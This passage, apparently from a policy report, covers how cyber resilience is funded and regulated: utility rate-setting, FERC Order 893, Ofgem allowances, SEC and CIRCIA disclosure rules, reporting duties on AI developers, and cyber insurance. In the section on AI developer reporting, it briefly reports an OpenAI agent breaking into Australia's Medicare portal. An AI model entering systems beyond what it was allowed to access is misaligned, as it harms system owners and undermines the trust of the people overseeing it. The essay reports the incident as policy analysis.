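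The EU has chosen strict liability for a narrower set of harms. Its new product liability rules apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People don't have to prove negligence to claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data caused by a defective product, and a lack of security updates can count as a defect. Businesses can't claim under these rules, so a hospital that loses a week's income to ransomware still has to rely on its contract. Free software that volunteers develop outside any business is exempt.

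Cheap AI testing strengthens the case for negligence liability. In the Wiz and Irregular test, AI agents solved most of the challenges for a tiny fraction of the cost of hiring human experts. Searching a full commercial product would cost more than solving one of those challenges, but a court could now reasonably expect a small supplier to run an AI scan before release. Previously, the supplier could not have afforded to have experts do the same search.

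## How regulated utilities recover the cost of resilience

A legal duty to improve security doesn't determine who pays for the work. An ordinary firm can raise its prices, at the risk of losing customers. Most people can't choose whose wires run to their house, so a regulator limits what the electricity company may charge them. If the regulator leaves out the cost of a security project when it sets that limit, the company has to pay for the project out of profits.

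In the United States, state commissions regulate local delivery, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. The usual formula for a company's yearly revenue is

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × asset base).

The asset base is the money that investors have put into equipment and not yet recovered. Depreciation repays part of it each year, and the allowed return on the rest covers interest for lenders and profit for shareholders.

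### From a $50 million investment to a bill

Suppose a utility with 1 million customers spends $50 million on backup control systems that last ten years, plus $4 million a year on staff to run them. Lenders provide half of the $50 million at 5% interest. Shareholders provide the other half, and the regulator allows them a 9.7% return, the figure Kansas regulators used for transmission charges in a settlement reported by the Parsons Sun. The average return is 7.35%. The utility also pays 21% tax on the shareholders' profit and collects the cost of that tax from customers.

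| | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $4.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Depreciation | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Taxes | $0.64 million | $0.06 million |
| Return on the asset base | $3.68 million | $0.37 million |
| Total | $13.32 million | $9.43 million |
| Per customer | $13.32 | $9.43 |

If every customer pays the same amount, the project adds $1.11 to each monthly bill in the first year. Excluding staff costs, customers pay about $74 million over ten years for equipment that cost $50 million, much as a buyer with a mortgage pays more than the price of the house.

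### Why utilities prefer equipment to staff

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this kind of regulation can lead a company to buy too much equipment. Let c be the true cost of capital and s the higher return that the regulator allows. The company then plans as if capital cost only

c − λ(s − c) / (1 − λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the regulator's limit binds. With c at 7%, s at 8% and λ at 0.5, the company treats capital as if it cost 6%. Tests of this effect on real utilities have given mixed results, and it reverses if the allowed return is too low.

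The bias matters for cybersecurity because much of the work consists of staff time, training and rented software, which regulators normally treat as operating costs that earn no return. Suppose a cloud service could replace the $50 million of equipment for $6 million a year. Customers would pay $60 million over ten years instead of $74 million, but shareholders would lose the return on the equipment. If they would have accepted a return of 8.5%, the extra 1.2 percentage points on the half of the equipment they financed would be worth about $1.65 million over the ten years.

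The timing of price resets also favours spending on equipment over staff. Many regulators reset prices only every few years, so a utility that hires ten analysts just after a reset pays them out of profits until the next one. The utility also has to wait to recover spending on new equipment, but after the next reset it can still earn a return on whatever it hasn't yet written off.

The risk that a regulator will reject the spending, however, discourages utilities from investing. In 1989 the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania rule that kept the cost of cancelled nuclear plants off customers' bills, even though the decision to build them had been reasonable at the time. In March 2026 the British energy regulator, Ofgem, disallowed £11.2 million that the country's smart-meter network company had already spent, according to Investegate's *Ofgem final decision on DCC cost allowances* (2026).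 Ofgem had first challenged £30.8 million, but accepted part of it after the company supplied more evidence.

Security projects are especially exposed to this risk because a backup control centre that nobody has needed can look like a waste, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. In the example, a 3.3% chance of losing the whole $50 million would cancel out the shareholders' extra $1.65 million. A utility may therefore build too many substations, which regulators understand, and still avoid unfamiliar security projects.

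### What an avoided outage is worth

Regulators often judge spending on reliability by the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity. Researchers estimate it by surveying customers or by dividing a business's output by the power it uses. A 2013 study by the consultancy London Economics put it at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour for British households and small firms at the winter peak. The benefit of a project is then

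reduction in the chance of an outage × electricity lost × value of lost load.

If all 1 million customers in the example lost power for a day, and each normally uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, they would go without 30,000 megawatt-hours. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the outage would cost them $300 million. The company, which charges 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for delivery, would lose only $1.5 million of revenue, or 0.5% of what the public loses. It therefore has little financial reason of its own to prevent the outage.

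The project costs customers an average of $11.4 million a year. To be worth that, it would have to cut the yearly chance of a one-day outage by 3.8 percentage points. By the same method, a ten-day outage would cause a loss of $3 billion, so a cut of 0.38 percentage points would be enough.

Multiplying the loss from a one-day outage by ten gives a poor estimate of the loss from a ten-day outage. Some losses speed up as generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop and medicines spoil. Others grow more slowly, since a factory can make up part of its lost output later. Losses also depend on the area affected. A family can stay with friends if one street loses power, but not if the whole region does. Surveys offer little help because most people have never lived through a long outage. A widely used American calculator from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory covers interruptions of up to 24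 hours.

The Texas blackouts of February 2021 show how large the error can be. At the worst point, operators cut off about 20,000 megawatts of demand, and the cuts lasted about 70 hours. At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the price cap that Texas then used as a stand-in for the value of lost load, the unserved electricity was worth at most $12.6 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported early estimates of total losses of $80 billion to $130 billion. Some of those losses were damage from the cold itself, such as burst pipes, so the blackout doesn't account for the whole difference.

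If a ten-day outage cost $9 billion instead of $3 billion, the project would need to cut the yearly chance of one by only 0.13 percentage points to justify its cost. Nobody can estimate the probability of a successful attack on the grid that precisely, so a regulator could reasonably approve or reject the project.

### FERC Order 893

In 2021 Congress told FERC to reward utilities for voluntary cybersecurity spending. FERC did so through Order 893, which it approved by three votes to one in April 2023, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Authorizes Targeted Utility Incentive Rate Options for Advanced Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Only utilities that charge rates based on their costs can apply. Under the rules described in FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*, the spending has to improve security materially, and no law or standard may already require it. FERC presumes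 that measures on a published list meet the first condition, but the utility has to prove that any other measure does. A utility can also apply if it complies early with an approved standard that hasn't yet taken effect.

FERC's order *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023) covers equipment and also services such as training, incident response and cloud storage. A utility can record such an expense as a regulatory asset, which the Kentucky Public Service Commission describes as a cost that a company capitalises only because of a regulator's decision. The utility recovers the money over up to five years and earns a return on the remaining balance. This counters the bias towards equipment, because a utility can now earn a return on a monitoring contract just as it does on a server.

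The reward ends if the measure becomes mandatory. It lasts up to five years for most measures, but utilities can receive it for longer on the cost of belonging to a threat-sharing programme, even if they are already members. That part of the order supports shared detection, which firms tend to underfund.

FERC had also proposed a bonus of two percentage points on shareholders' returns. RTO Insider's *FERC Reluctantly Proposes Cybersecurity Incentives* traces the idea to a directive from Congress. On the $50 million project, the bonus would have been worth $2 million over five years. The final order left it out, according to the American Public Power Association. Commissioner James Danly dissented, arguing that the order didn't follow Congress's instruction to encourage investment.

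The remaining reward was small. If a utility defers $10 million over five years at the returns in the example, it collects about $2.2 million extra. Most of this only pays investors for waiting, and about $180,000 is above the least they would have accepted. In exchange, the utility has to make a rate filing and report on the spending each year.

Morgan Lewis, a law firm, questioned in *FERC Approves Rate Incentives for Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) whether the order would achieve much, since it excluded most sellers that charge market prices and cut the proposed rewards. The firm's *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities* (September 2024) concluded that the order had not yet met its main aim. Low uptake doesn't necessarily mean low spending, because many transmission companies update their charges every year to match their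 costs. They already recover security expenses quickly, and deferral would only delay that recovery.

Mandatory standards reach far more of the grid. PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension* counts 1,492 American organisations that must follow 12 standards for protecting critical infrastructure, with paperwork that costs about $64 million a year, or $43,000 each. Standards also make costs easier to recover, since a regulator would struggle to call legally required spending imprudent. But most of the grid's computer systems are in a "low impact" category with fewer requirements (FERC, 2026). Order 893 could pay for better protection of those systems, but only where a utility chooses to apply.

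### Ring-fenced cyber money in Britain

Ofgem sets most of a network company's revenue in advance and gives cybersecurity its own allowances. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) covers electricity transmission and the gas networks from April 2026 to March 2031. It uses three mechanisms:

- Most of the money is tied to specific projects. If a company doesn't deliver them in full, Ofgem can take money back.
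- A flexible fund pays for small projects that are clearly needed but whose design and cost are still uncertain. Companies lose whatever they don't use.
- Companies can ask for changes in the first week of April 2028 if the threat, government policy or the available technology has changed significantly. Ofgem can open another window at any time.

Ofgem adds a fixed share of a company's total spending to its asset base, whether the money goes on equipment or staff. This removes much of the bias toward capital spending that Averch and Johnson described. Companies also keep part of any saving. National Gas, whose share is 39%, would keep £390,000 if it finished a £10 million project for £9 million. However, Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) excludes routine costs such as software licences from the cyber allowances, so companies have to weigh them against everything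 else in the general budget.

Ofgem checks delivery against the 16 principles of a national cyber framework. These checks protect customers better than a forecast alone, though completing every project doesn't guarantee security. Companies had asked for the review in 2028 instead of 2029, mainly because the flexible fund covers only the first three years. Even 2028 is a long wait when attackers can exploit new flaws within days, so Ofgem's readiness to open an earlier window matters a great deal.

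No regulator gave AI-enabled attacks as the reason for approving a utility's spending in any prominent decision from 2025 or 2026. Ofgem expected compliance with Britain's 2018 security rules to be the main reason for cyber investment. It mentioned AI as one reason to expect companies to become 1% more efficient each year. Regulators may have discussed AI attacks in private, since Ofgem puts companies' cyber allowances in confidential annexes.

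### Overbuilding, secrecy and household bills

Consumer groups have good reason to distrust a company that earns more when it builds more, and secrecy makes the problem worse. Ofgem normally consults the public before it grants extra money, but it skipped that step for its *RIIO-2 Physical Security Re-opener Final Determinations 2025* (2025) because the projects were sensitive. Outsiders also can't be sure how large the flexible cyber fund may be, because Ofgem's 2024 method capped it at 20% of a company's cyber allowance, while the final document gives the cap as 20% of total expenditure, a far larger sum.

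Utilities are right that publishing a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding total spending. A regulator could publish totals for the whole industry and let security-cleared consumer advocates examine the details. The advocates would need technical help, as would many regulators. In September 2026 NARUC, the national association of American state utility regulators, ran a course called *Cybersecurity Training for State Regulatory Commissions*, which included sessions on the difficulties of cost recovery.

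Charges on bills also take a larger share of income from poor households. A $13.32 charge is ten times as large a share of a $20,000 income as of a $200,000 income. Funding the project through income tax would be fairer, but it would then compete with other public spending every year. The utilities' best argument for charging customers is that customers already bear nearly all the cost of an outage, so a cheap and effective defence saves customers money even if shareholders profit from it.

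Some regulators protect customers better than others. The Michigan Public Service Commission approved $282.5 million of ring-fenced grid spending for 2027, after DTE Electric had asked for $466.1 million (*Commission approves additional $242M for DTE Electric grid upgrades*, 2026). Ohio decided in July to let utilities charge for projected spending. It also rejected proposals for refunds when forecasts prove too high, a decision the Ohio Manufacturers' Association criticizes in *PUCO Rejects Customer Safeguards in Rate-Case Rules* (2026). If an Ohio utility forecast $50 million of security work and did only $30 million, customers could pay for the $20 million of work it didn't do.

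*Inside the 'pressure cooker'* (Howland, 2026) reports that the president of NARUC said in November that newly elected leaders and customers were questioning the foundations of utility regulation. *Affordability concerns drive momentum for performance-based ratemaking* (Trabish, 2026) describes growing interest in linking utilities' profits to their performance. This would work for ordinary power cuts, which happen often enough to measure, but it would work badly for rare cyberattacks, because even a company with no defences can go five years without one.

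### Water systems and hospitals

Publicly owned water systems have no shareholders to reward and often no outside regulator to approve a security charge. A town council or local board usually sets the price, so members who vote for a higher bill may have to defend it at the next election. The systems can borrow to spread the cost of equipment over many years, but lenders are less willing to finance salaries.

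Most hospitals can't add a security charge. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, generally pays a set price for each type of hospital stay, so a hospital that spends $1 million on backups gets no more per patient. Medicare pays some small rural hospitals according to their costs, but it covers only its own patients' share of those costs. The rest has to come from other budgets, donations or grants.

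Free public services used to fill part of the gap for such operators, but these are shrinking. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, stopped offering six free assessments for critical infrastructure, according to Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026). An electricity company can ask its regulator for permission to buy replacements and charge customers for them, but a village water system would have to find the money in its existing budget or raise its own prices.

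## Mandatory disclosure of risks and incidents

A disclosure law makes an organisation reveal its risks or security failures, but leaves it free to decide what to do about them. Such laws cost governments little and, unlike detailed security standards, don't go out of date when attackers change their methods. But they only improve security if somebody reacts to the information.

| Who reacts | How | What this requires |
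|---|---|---|
| Investors | They pay less for shares in a poorly protected company | The company has traded shares, and investors can tell good security from bad |
| Customers | They move to a safer competitor | Customers have a choice and can compare suppliers |
| Directors | They question managers and approve more spending | Directors understand the answers, or fear public embarrassment |
| Regulators and insurers | They warn others, write better rules and set prices for cover | Reports are prompt and consistent, and someone has time to analyse them |

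A listed bank may feel pressure from all four groups. A village water system has no shareholders, and its customers can't leave.

The first three groups can make a breach more expensive for the company that suffers it. In the first Gordon-Loeb example, the firm ignores the harm to outsiders and spends $347,000 on security, when $532,000 would be best for society. If disclosing a breach cost the firm an extra $2 million in lost business, its most profitable level of spending would rise to about $390,000. It would reach $532,000 only if disclosure cost $10 million, the same as the harm to outsiders. Investors have no reason to make the firm's loss equal that harm. A 1% fall in the share price costs the owners of a $1 billion company $10 million and the owners of a $100 billion company $1 billion, even if the two breaches did the same harm to outsiders.

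### What breach-notification laws achieved

In 2003 California began to require organisations to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. Other states followed at different times, and by 2018 all 50 had such a law. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) estimated the laws' effect by comparing identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without a law, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. In an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, they had found no statistically significant effect.

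The 6% doesn't show that firms became more secure. Someone who receives a notice can freeze their credit file or watch their bank account, which would reduce identity theft even if no firm changed anything. The complaints are also an imperfect measure of identity theft, because many victims never complain, and a notice may prompt some to do so.

Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured firms' behaviour more directly, by tracking the age of the software on their web servers. Notification laws led firms to run only slightly newer versions. Musaib Ashraf and Jayanthi Sunder (2023) found that investors accepted lower returns from companies after these laws took effect, and attributed this to managers' efforts to reduce the risk of a breach. Neither study measured security budgets. Together they suggest that disclosure changes what firms do, but by much less than the gap between private and social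 spending in the example.

In a 2016 RAND survey, only 11% of Americans who had received notice of a data breach stopped dealing with the company. Many of the rest may not have known of a safer alternative.

### How investors and boards react

Share prices fall after a breach, though usually not by much. Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that share prices fell by roughly 1% when attackers took customers' financial information, and found no clear effect otherwise. They also found that boards paid more attention to risk after an attack and cut chief executives' bonuses.

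These falls overstate the incentive that disclosure creates. Part of any fall reflects repairs, lawsuits and lost sales that the company would have faced even if it had kept the breach secret. Only the extra loss from disclosure gives the company a new reason to invest in security, and that loss also gives it a reason to hide the breach.

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) found signs that companies hide the worst attacks. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when others discovered an attack the company had withheld, compared with 0.7% for attacks companies disclosed themselves. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack. But if companies mainly reveal the milder cases, anyone who relies on their disclosures will underestimate the risk.

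### The SEC's 2023 rule

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, adopted a cybersecurity disclosure rule with two main parts. Item 106 requires companies to describe each year how they find and manage cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks and what expertise managers have, according to Davis Polk's *Your 2025 Form 10-K roadmap*. Item 1.05 requires companies to report an incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* explains that the report must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely financial effects. A company can delay the report only if the US Attorney General agrees in writing that publication would endanger national security or public safety.

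The four days start when the company judges the incident material, not when it discovers the attack. The rule forbids companies from dragging out that judgement, but outsiders can rarely tell slow analysis from deliberate delay. Materiality also depends on harm to investors, so a large software company might consider a break-in too small to matter to its own finances, even if the attackers could use it to reach hundreds of hospitals.

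Banks have led the campaign against the rule. In *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the securities-industry association SIFMA and four other financial trade groups ask the SEC to repeal both parts. They argue that early reports alert other criminals to a weakness the victim is still trying to fix, and that descriptions of security processes help attackers plan. They also say that gangs pressure victims to pay by threatening to report them to the SEC. One gang, ALPHV, filed a complaint in November 2023 against MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, although the duty to report incidents had not yet begun.

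The objection about timing is stronger than the one about detail. A public report can reveal an attack before the victim has contained it, and the process for requesting a delay is hard to complete in four days. As for detail, the rule doesn't require technical information that would hamper the response. SIFMA also complains that companies' annual descriptions are now so alike that investors learn little from them, and descriptions that generic can't help attackers much either.

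Other evidence on generic wording is mixed. He Li, Won Gyun No and Tawei Wang (2018) found that before the SEC issued its earlier guidance in 2011, companies that mentioned cyber risk in their annual reports were more likely to report an incident later. Once the guidance had prompted more companies to mention it, a mention was no longer a useful predictor. But Chris Florackis and colleagues (2023) found that companies whose descriptions of cyber risk resembled those of past victims were more likely to suffer an attack, and that their shares returned up to 8.3% a year more than others'. This fits the idea that investors demand compensation for cyber risk, in which case better security would make it cheaper for a company to raise money. Both studies used reports from before the 2023 rule.

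Incident reports have become less consistent. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents. SIFMA counts about 50 cyber reports since then under Item 8.01, a voluntary category with no deadline, while reports under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025. The trade groups conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary. But the shift makes incidents harder to compare, so the reports are less useful as data for regulators and insurers.

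Fear of lawsuits also makes companies cautious, because they have to describe an attack before they understand it and shareholders can sue over mistakes. In November 2025 the SEC dropped its own case against SolarWinds, the software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* reports that lawyers still expected scrutiny and companies were struggling to describe AI-related threats while still learning about them. Protecting honest early estimates, as the trade groups request if the rule stays, would reduce this problem without ending disclosure.

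The rule's future is uncertain. SEC chair Paul Atkins opened a wider review of company disclosures in January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 April (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In June the banks were still trying to get the cyber rule scrapped. In November, Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reported on proposed cuts to another part of the disclosure rules. When proposing to repeal the SEC's climate rule, Atkins said that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (Goodwin's *SEC proposes to rescind the climate related disclosure rules*, 2026). BCLP's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* lists a suggestion to simplify Item 106 so that it doesn't shame companies into changing their practices.

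That is a reasonable aim for an agency whose job is to inform investors. But for resilience, one of the main benefits of disclosure is the pressure it puts on boards to change their practices. SIFMA says some companies may have adopted internal processes to fit Item 106. This is weak evidence that the pressure works, but it isn't evidence that the new processes stop attacks.

### Confidential reports to the government

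The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, relies on the fourth group in the table. Organisations would report to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which could warn others without naming the victim.

| | SEC rule | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Listed companies | Critical-infrastructure organisations that the final rule covers |
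| What starts the clock | A decision that the incident is material | A reasonable belief that a qualifying incident has occurred |
| Deadline | Four business days | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| Who sees the report | Everyone | The government, which publishes anonymised findings |

CIRCIA's reporting duties have not begun. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for completing it. In July 2026 it expected to finish by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA. Others can report voluntarily,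 and their reports are protected from public disclosure. CISA's new form collects details of malware, deception of staff, hacking techniques and insiders in standard terms, so that analysts can recognise when several attacks belong to one campaign.

A shared warning system of this kind could be good value. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years and produce about 210,000 reports, or roughly $12,000 each. If one report in 100 led to a warning that prevented a $1.2 million breach elsewhere, the system would cover its cost. Nobody knows whether the real share would be higher or lower, because it depends on how quickly CISA can analyse the reports and whether the people it warns can act. The agency has also been cutting its free services.

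Many companies object more to reporting the same attack repeatedly than to reporting itself. SIFMA counts at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements for financial institutions. The White House's cyber director said in September that officials had focused heavily on fitting CIRCIA around existing rules (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

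Companies also prefer confidentiality. The groups opposing the SEC's rule want Congress to keep a law that protects companies when they share threat information privately (Pape, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, 2026). In November, infrastructure operators cited AI threats when they asked for a ten-year renewal of that law (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). Their preference is partly self-interested, since a secret report doesn't lose them customers. But secrecy should also make reports franker, and a warning about an attacker's method is just as useful without the victim's name. However, confidential reporting can't put public pressure on a careless company.

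Any reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for breaches. Suppose a monitoring system would find an intrusion early and save a company $1.5 million, but reporting the intrusion would cost it $2 million. The company is better off not looking, unless it expects someone else to expose the breach. Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme (2016) modelled compulsory reports to authorities and found this problem hard to correct with fines, because an auditor can't distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Legal protection for prompt reports lowers the cost of reporting, and a separate duty to monitor systems would also help.

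### Reporting duties on AI developers

Three recent sets of rules require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents:

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
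| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. SB 53 also makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model.

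SB 53 covers a narrow set of incidents. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody, so the law probably required no report. Even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California, not to Services Australia, which OpenAI took at least four weeks to warn. Requiring developers to warn the owner of any system their models have entered would have been more useful to the agency, and would cost developers almost nothing.

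The published documents are also of little use to hospitals and water companies. A developer's framework covers how the company tests its own models and when it would hold one back. A hospital's security manager needs to know which products attackers are targeting and which patch to install first. Attackers exploit new flaws within days, so the anonymised annual summaries that SB 53 requires from 2027 will arrive too late to help with this.

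Capability tests are more useful because they give advance notice. Publicly released models took about three months to match Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack. A hospital that understood the Mythos result had those three months to separate its networks and test its backups. Most hospitals would need a body such as a regulator or an industry warning centre to translate the result into those steps. Those below the cyber poverty line would also need money to carry them out.

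### Scoring companies' contributions to resilience

Another approach is to assess how a company's products affect everyone else's ability to cope. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues designed for countries, to companies that deploy AI agents. Four of its 16 proposed indicators cover how a company adds to society's vulnerability, such as how widely it deploys agents and how much they can do without approval. Another four cover coping, including whether customers can halt an agent and whether anyone repairs the harm it causes. The other eight cover longer-term adaptation, such as outside testing, public incident reports and defensive tools for others.

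Simons and colleagues tested the method by searching 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorting 142 relevant passages by indicator. Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience matched what it sells, such as identity controls for agents and security software. It was weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, including firm limits on dangerous models and compensation for people whom agents harm. Simons and colleagues call its disclosure of incidents "thin and inconsistent". Microsoft reported that no "incident-level" events in 2024 came from AI malfunctions, but they question how the company defined such events.

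The method measures what a company publishes, and Simons and colleagues say they couldn't check whether Microsoft had put its stated measures into practice. They have not yet tested whether different researchers would sort the passages the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents. Some classifications look debatable. For example, they write in their discussion that the documents didn't cover rapid intervention, but their table of evidence includes a Microsoft tool that detects and stops risky actions by agents.

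If regulators used such scores to reward companies, lawyers could add the right phrases to public documents without changing any product, much as companies did with cyber risk in their annual reports. Indicators based on tests would be harder to game. An inspector could measure how long a customer takes to shut down a faulty agent, or how many days pass between a developer discovering an incident and warning the victim (at least 29 in the Medicare breach).

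## Insurance for correlated losses and state reinsurance

An insurer pays when its clients suffer a breach, so it has more reason than most of their shareholders or customers to find out how secure they are. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that an insurer that reduces its clients' risks can lower its premiums and win business from rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it also keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss it prevents.

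Insurance also pays for recovery. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' group, puts the average payout at close to 70% of incident costs for small and medium-sized clients in the United States, Canada and Britain. About half of claims spending goes to lawyers, forensic investigators and other specialists, whom a small clinic would struggle to find during an attack.

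### Why correlation makes cover expensive

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from that average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3 million.

Now suppose that all 1,000 clients use the same software and one flaw would hit them all. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation rises to about $99 million. These are correlated losses, which have a common cause and hit many insured parties at once.

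A small correlation is enough to cause trouble. If ρ is the correlation between any two clients' losses, the standard deviation for n clients is the independent figure multiplied by

√(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 clients and a correlation of just 0.01, it more than triples, to $10.4 million.

Correlation raises prices because the insurer has to hold enough money for the bad year. Suppose it must be able to pay all claims in 99.5% of years, and investors want an extra 8% a year on the capital they put at risk. Ignoring office costs, it has to collect total premiums of

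P = (E + 0.08Q) / 1.08,

where E is its expected claims and Q is the most it must be able to pay. With independent losses, Q is about $19 million and each client pays $10,700. With one shared flaw, Q is $1 billion and each client pays $83,300. A firm with an expected loss of $10,000 might well pay the first price, but few would pay the second.

Real cyber risk lies between these cases. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, has made the best-known argument that it lies too close to the second. A property insurer can balance homes in Ohio against homes in Florida, but FDD (2025) argues that cyber insurers can't balance their risks by geography, company size or industry. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the US Treasury, notes that three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers and three companies dominate cloud infrastructure.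 An AI tool that found one flaw in a shared system could expose thousands of organisations at once.

Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own large losses, normally spreads such risks further. Large reinsurers can do this for cyber risk because they also cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which have little to do with software flaws. FDD says reinsurance can't spread cyber risk because every insurer's clients depend on the same technology, but that applies to a reinsurer that covers only cyber risk. Natural disasters now cost the industry over $100 billion in a typical year, so reinsurers could absorb a cyber loss of $30 billion. They are wary mainly because nobody can tell them with confidence whether the worst case is $30 billion or $300 billion.

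### The cyber market in 2026

Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects worldwide cyber premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026, about two-thirds of them in North America. Most small businesses still have no cover:

| Type of business | Share with cyber insurance | Premiums in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 5–10% | $4.9 billion, together with small and medium-sized firms |
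| Small and medium-sized | 10–20% | (included above) |
| Mid-market | 40–50% | $4.1 billion |
| Large | 60–70% | $7.4 billion |

Many large companies have too little cover for a severe attack. Swiss Re estimates that large US companies buy an average of $120 million of cover, and that about ten losses a year have exceeded that amount.

Insurance pays for only a small share of the damage from cyberattacks. FDD compares the roughly $3 billion that US-based insurers paid on US claims in 2023 with a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. Those insurers hold about three-quarters of the market, so the whole market probably paid around $4 billion, or 4% to 7% of the estimated 2016 cost. The White House figure includes stolen trade secrets, which cyber policies rarely cover, so insurers pay a larger share of the losses they offer to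 cover.

Cover has become cheaper while AI has made attacks easier. Swiss Re's figures show prices falling by about 13% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026, the fourth yearly fall in a row. Swiss Re attributes this to insurers offering more cover than clients want to buy, and reports that AI-related claims are still limited. The fall doesn't show that the risk of a catastrophe has shrunk. Insurers who base competitive prices on recent claims can underestimate rare, large losses, as homeowners do when they drop flood insurance after a few dry years.

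### Catastrophe bonds and modelled losses

Insurers can also pass extreme risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. Suppose investors put $100 million into a safe account for three years, and the insurer pays them extra interest for the risk. If a cyber catastrophe costs the insurer more than an agreed amount in that time, the insurer can take some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is already in the account, the insurer doesn't have to worry that a reinsurer will go bankrupt in the same catastrophe.

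The London insurer Beazley arranged the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, for $45 million. By the end of 2024 it had sold three larger ones worth $510 million in total. These sums help one insurer but are small next to the losses that worry the industry. A cyber disaster could also push down share prices, so investors know these bonds may lose money at the same time as the rest of their portfolio, which rarely happens with hurricane bonds.

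The models behind these bonds disagree widely. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared several, and their estimates of insurers' worldwide losses in a 1-in-200 year ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. That is roughly one to two years of premiums at the 2026 level. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated the same year that a major attack on a payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The estimates describe different events, but the gap between them suggests that governments and uninsured businesses would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe.

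Catastrophe models are less reliable for AI risks. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of historical data as the core difficulty in insuring these risks or selling bonds on them. A modeller with 50 years of hurricane records can at least check a forecast against them, but nobody has comparable records of attacks by thousands of AI agents.

### War exclusions after NotPetya

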